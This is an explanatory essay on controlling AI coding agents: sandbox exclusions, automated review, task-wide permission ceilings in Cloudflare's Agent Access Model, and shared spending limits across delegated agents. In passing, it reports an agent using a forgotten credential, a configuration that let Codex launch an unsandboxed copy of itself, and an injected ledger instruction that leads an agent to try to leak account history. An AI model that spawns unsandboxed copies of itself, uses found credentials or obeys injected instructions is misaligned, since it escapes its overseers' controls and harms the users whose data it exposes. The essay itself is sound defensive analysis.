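Strict limits interfere with ordinary work. According to Anthropic, `docker`, which runs programs in containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` may be unable to verify secure connections there. Anthropic suggests adding such tools to `excludedCommands` so that they run outside the sandbox.

Excluding a tool from the sandbox solves the immediate problem but removes protection where it would be useful. `terraform` creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, and `gcloud` can do the same with the developer's Google Cloud account. Access to Docker can amount to control of the whole computer, a risk Anthropic warns about for Docker's communication socket. If a developer excludes these three tools, the sandbox still covers harmless commands, but only the application's checks restrict the most powerful ones.

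Network limits create similar pressure. A strict list of allowed domains would have stopped the PocketOS agent's request to Railway, but a developer who regularly deploys to Railway would probably have put it on the list. In that case, only a token with narrower permissions could have helped.

Developers who tire of prompts often remove more restrictions than they need to. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as `python`, but doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One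 configuration file let Codex start a second copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

OpenAI recommends narrow rules because broad ones often erase the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard. For example, it suggests allowing `cargo test`, which tests Rust programs, instead of `python` or `curl`. Auto mode in Claude Code ignores the broadest rules while it is on, so the commands they allowed go to the reviewer again. The greatest benefit of automated review is probably that it gives developers who would otherwise have switched off every check a mode they are willing to leave on.

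Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for developers who used to read each prompt carefully. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using auto mode in isolated environments, because the reviewer may let some risky actions through. The sandbox limits the damage from the reviewer's errors, and the reviewer can stop some harmful actions that the sandbox permits, such as an upload to an allowed domain. Incidents in 2026 showed that isolation can fail too.

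Anthropic still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to production systems. The study with testers suggests that such reviews work better when prompts are rare. A company could rely on the sandbox and the automated reviewer for routine work and reserve prompts for a few commands, such as those that deploy software or delete cloud resources.

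## One limit shared by several agents: Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

A sandbox or a task policy usually limits one agent at a time. When an agent divides its work among other agents, each can stay within its own limits while together they do more than the user allowed. In August 2026, Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for other companies, published a proposal to set limits for the whole task.

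In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock defines an agent as one run of one task. All the work in that run forms a "task execution graph", which has a single maximum set of permissions, the "capability ceiling", and a single trust level. If the same program runs again the next night, it starts a new graph with new permissions. The trust level determines which permissions the task still has, and is not a judgement about the model. It can only fall, so Silverlock calls the mechanism that lowers it the Trust Ratchet.

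### A task from start to expiry

In Silverlock's example, a finance team's agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to a chat channel. Somebody has approved a template for this task in advance. When a run starts, an access service keeps only the permissions shared by the template, whoever started the run and the agent's service, then applies the resource owners' rules. The resulting ceiling on the agent's access lasts ten minutes and covers fetching the report, reading the two ledgers, contacting the processor's support desk and posting a summary.

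Another service issues a credential for this task. It works only with a key held by the harness, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls. A copy left in a forgotten file, like the credential the PocketOS agent found, would be useless without that key.

The agent then fetches the report, which the policy classifies as protected. The harness withholds the report while the system removes the permissions to contact the processor and its support desk. The harness also stops work that relies on the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections. The model receives the report only after every component that enforces the limits has confirmed the change.

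One ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness blocks it. The network would also block a direct connection to the support desk. The agent can still post its summary, but only in a fixed format with a status and totals, so it cannot add the account history there.

The example involves only one agent, but Silverlock's definitions also cover delegation. If the agent gave one ledger to a helper, the helper's work would belong to the same graph. The helper would lose access to the support desk when the agent did, even if the helper never read the report.

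The credential expires no later than the end of the task. Renewing it does not restore a removed permission or extend the task's maximum lifetime. Work that needs broader permissions has to start as a newly authorised task, and any protected data passed to that task keeps its restrictions.

The example also shows a drawback that Silverlock does not discuss. The template gives the agent access to the support desk so that it can handle certain exceptions. But the agent loses this access before it can read the report, so it cannot contact the support desk about a discrepancy it finds between the report and the ledgers. To allow this, the company would need a second task or a narrower support operation that remains available.

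### What Cloudflare has built

Silverlock calls the model "a reference architecture" and supports it with the ledger example, not with measurements or a report of a working system. Existing OAuth standards cover parts of it. Token Exchange can issue narrower credentials, and DPoP ties a token to a key. Neither defines the task templates, the Trust Ratchet or the state that the harness and network must share.

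Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the proposal. *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, by Jones, Samborski and Liao, lists it among the product launches for 5 August. Silverlock suggests placing the controls in "a programmable network and compute platform", which Cloudflare sells.

One of those products, WriteGuard, already checks tool calls on Cloudflare's own MCP servers and is in private beta for customers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson say in *WriteGuard* that the company's internal portal connects 27 servers, up from 13 in April. WriteGuard assigns each tool to one of four risk tiers, labels agents' changes and can block a tool entirely. Cloudflare has blocked `merge_mr`, which merges code, because merging usually triggers a deployment.

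However, agents using WriteGuard keep the permissions of the employee they work for instead of getting a credential for each task. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that separate agent accounts would create a second set of permissions to manage and make it less clear who is responsible for an agent. These objections are reasonable, but because WriteGuard doesn't use a credential for each task, Cloudflare's experience with it is not evidence that the Agent Access Model works. Cloudflare also lets customers restrict an agent to individual Workers, the programs that run on its platform.

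The closest product to a shared limit is a planned wallet for agents. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) describes an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum transaction size. If several agents paid from the same wallet, its allowance could cap their total spending. As of 19 August, customers could only reserve a wallet name and could not yet hold or spend money (Cloudflare, 2026).

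### Two agents and one permitted purchase

Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each obeys its own limit, but the user ends up with two items.

Narrowing permissions at each delegation does not prevent this. Neither purchasing agent has a broader permission than the first agent, so every check of a single agent succeeds. If qᵢ is the quantity that agent i buys and L the user's limit, the system has to enforce

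q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ L.

The agents therefore need a common record of what they have bought. But a simple counter can fail if both agents read "one remaining" before either updates it. Both then buy an item and set the counter to zero. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that this final value looks valid even though the agents have exceeded the limit.

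The repair is to reserve the permission before the purchase, checking the remaining quantity and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. For a purchase of quantity q, the record does the following:

if used + reserved + q ≤ L, then add q to reserved; otherwise refuse.

Suppose agent A asks first. Since 0 + 0 + 1 ≤ 1, it gets the reservation. Agent B's sum is 0 + 1 + 1, which exceeds the limit, so the system refuses its request. When the seller confirms A's purchase, the item moves from "reserved" to "used".

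Silverlock's proposal has no such counter. A company could use the Trust Ratchet to remove the permission to buy after the first purchase, but in Silverlock's description the harness holds back the response to a request rather than the request itself. Both agents could therefore have placed orders before the permission was removed. The ratchet is mainly meant to prevent data leaks, where holding back the response is enough because the model cannot disclose data it hasn't received.

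### A timeout and a revoked grant

Now suppose agent A reserves the item and sends the order, but gets no reply. Either the order never reached the seller, or the seller processed it and the reply was lost. A cannot tell which happened, even by waiting longer. If the system returns the reservation after a minute, B can use it to buy an item, and A's original order may still go through.

The reservation must therefore keep counting against the limit until the seller resolves the uncertainty. The table shows the permitted purchase, the timeout and a later revocation.

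| Event | Available | Reserved or uncertain | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user permits one purchase | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A reserves it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A sends the order and gets no reply | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The user revokes the grant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Either* the seller confirms the purchase | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Or* the seller confirms that it never accepted the order and never will | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, the purchase returns to the record, but nobody can use it because the user has revoked the grant. The words "and never will" matter because a delayed copy of the order could otherwise arrive after the system has released the reservation.

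Revocation prevents new reservations and retries, but an order the seller has already received may still go ahead unless the seller cancels it in time. Revocation also cannot recall information an agent has sent to somebody. Information still stored in the workflow needs separate controls on its use. Task expiry has similar limits, since a service can complete a request after the credential that authorised it has expired.

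If the user has not revoked the grant, the agent might retry the order. The retry should carry the original order's identifier so that a seller that supports duplicate detection can avoid filling it twice. However, Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may react to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the order or switch to another tool, and the new request would then have a different identifier. The reservation still prevents a second purchase because the new request needs its own allowance.

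Zhu and Wang extend this bookkeeping to systems where agents pass allowances to one another. At every moment, the following must hold:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + used + written off = issued.

"In transit" covers an allowance that one agent has given up and another has not yet received. "Written off" covers uncertain orders that an administrator has stopped trying to resolve, and no agent can use that part of the allowance again. A second condition requires every actual purchase to have exactly one entry in the record. Without it, the sum could be correct even if a purchase was missing from the record.

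The system permanently records that an order may go out before sending it, because otherwise a crash could leave a real purchase with no record. If the system crashes between the two steps, the allowance may remain blocked although nobody bought anything. Zhu and Wang accept this drawback in order to enforce the total. Refunding the second purchase would not be an adequate substitute, since the purchase has still happened and the refund can fail.

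The paper proves that the limit holds under stated assumptions, and it reports tests of the design with a model checker and with simulated crashes in a small two-process system. The assumptions are demanding. Agents must have no other way to place orders, and a gateway must prevent charges above the reserved amount and return reliable information about earlier orders. If a seller can charge more than the system reserved, no record on the buyer's side can guarantee the limit.

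### Narrowed credentials compared with a central record

Many designs for delegation use a credential that each agent can narrow before passing it on. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use Macaroons, tokens that contain a list of restrictions and a signature. The signature comes from a chain of HMACs, a one-way calculation that combines a secret with a text. If k is a secret held by the central authority, a token limited first to project data and then to reading has the signatures

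s₀ = HMAC(k, request number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "projects only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only").

An agent that receives s₂ can add another restriction by continuing the chain, without contacting the central authority. It cannot remove "read only", because it cannot calculate s₁ from s₂. Veski and colleagues report that delegation was 30 times faster than with Token Exchange, which contacts the authority each time, and used as little as a third of the bandwidth.

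But narrowing a token does not use it up, so an agent can give two others the same token for buying one item, and both copies are valid. Zhu and Wang describe a related design, AIP, whose tokens carry a spending ceiling in dollars that can only fall. The ceiling applies to each token separately, so other software still has to add up the spending across tokens.

Macaroons also leave CAPMAS partly dependent on the central authority, because the service checks each token with the authority when an agent uses it. The authority could update a shared record during that check, so enforcing a limit on the total might need no additional network request. But it would have to store the updated total reliably before each action.

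Agents that must work without a connection cannot share the part of a limit that has not been allocated to any of them. Zhu and Wang prove this with two agents that both know one purchase remains and then lose contact. If only one agent receives an order, it must approve the order for the system to remain usable offline. If both receive orders, neither can detect the other's, so both approve and exceed the limit.

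The alternative is to divide the limit among the agents in advance. If five agents share a limit of ten purchases, each could get two. Each agent can then work offline without the group exceeding the limit, but an agent that needs a third purchase has to stop even if the other four have bought nothing. Moving an unused purchase from one agent to another requires a connection. A limit of one cannot be divided, so only one agent can hold it.

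Narrowed credentials therefore suit operations that an agent may repeat freely, such as reading a public document. When the total matters, purchases, payments and messages to customers need either a shared record or a limit divided among the agents in advance.

A central check need not add much delay. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that keeps a task's history and budgets outside the agents and records budget use before each action. On an idle computer, 99% of its decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds. A busy service in another city would take longer, but the extra delay is usually acceptable for an online purchase.

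Muruaga also proves that an agent never has more of the budget left than the agent that delegated to it. If c is the amount already consumed, the proof requires

c(delegated agent) ≥ c(delegating agent).

This condition alone would not prevent the two purchases, because both agents could start with a consumption of zero. The agents must also share one counter that processes their requests one at a time.

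*Bounded Agents* also provides some indirect evidence for Cloudflare's ratchet. Its system can prohibit combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message, and prohibitions accumulate as agents delegate. In tests on AgentDojo, where the experimenter inserted the attacker's tool call directly, the system reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero. The task completion rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. These results apply to all of the system's checks together, so they don't show how much a shared budget alone would reduce task completion.

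### Objections to the model

No outside reply to Silverlock's proposal seems to have been published yet. Its main principle is not unusual, since OpenAI also advises companies to "constrain authority to the task at hand". The harder question is how a company would find out what each task requires.

Silverlock addresses this with the template, which a person writes once and the system uses for every run. This works for a nightly comparison of ledgers because the task hardly changes. An employee who types a new request every few minutes would need either a very general template or a program that derives permissions from the text, as Progent does. Veski and colleagues tested another such program, which retrieved the right set of permissions for about 90% of requests. At that rate, a busy assistant could have many tasks every day that fail or run with too many permissions.

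Cloudflare's model would improve templates by comparing them with records of what agents did. The system could suggest removing a permission that many successful runs never used, or adding one that agents repeatedly lacked. Silverlock warns that both kinds of evidence can mislead, and that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. A person therefore has to approve each change, which applies only to later tasks.

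An outage of the shared service could also stop every agent in the company, because Silverlock requires the service to "fail closed", meaning that agents lose access when it is unavailable. Even one component that fails to confirm a change can keep an agent from receiving protected data, though this is better than releasing the data without the restriction. Dividing budgets in advance would let some agents continue during an outage. It would not help if an attacker took over the central service, because Zhu and Wang, like Muruaga, assume that the enforcement infrastructure is trustworthy.

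The model also does not cover an agent that works for several people at once. In Silverlock's example, Alice can see revenue figures and Bob cannot. If the agent summarises a discussion using those figures and then answers Bob from the same context, it may disclose them. It can also leak information by reusing for Bob a stored answer it prepared for Alice. Silverlock proposes labelling the data, much as Fides does, but knows of no widely deployed system that keeps such labels attached all the way to the answer. For now, a company can run a separate task for each person or restrict the agent to information that everyone in the group may see.
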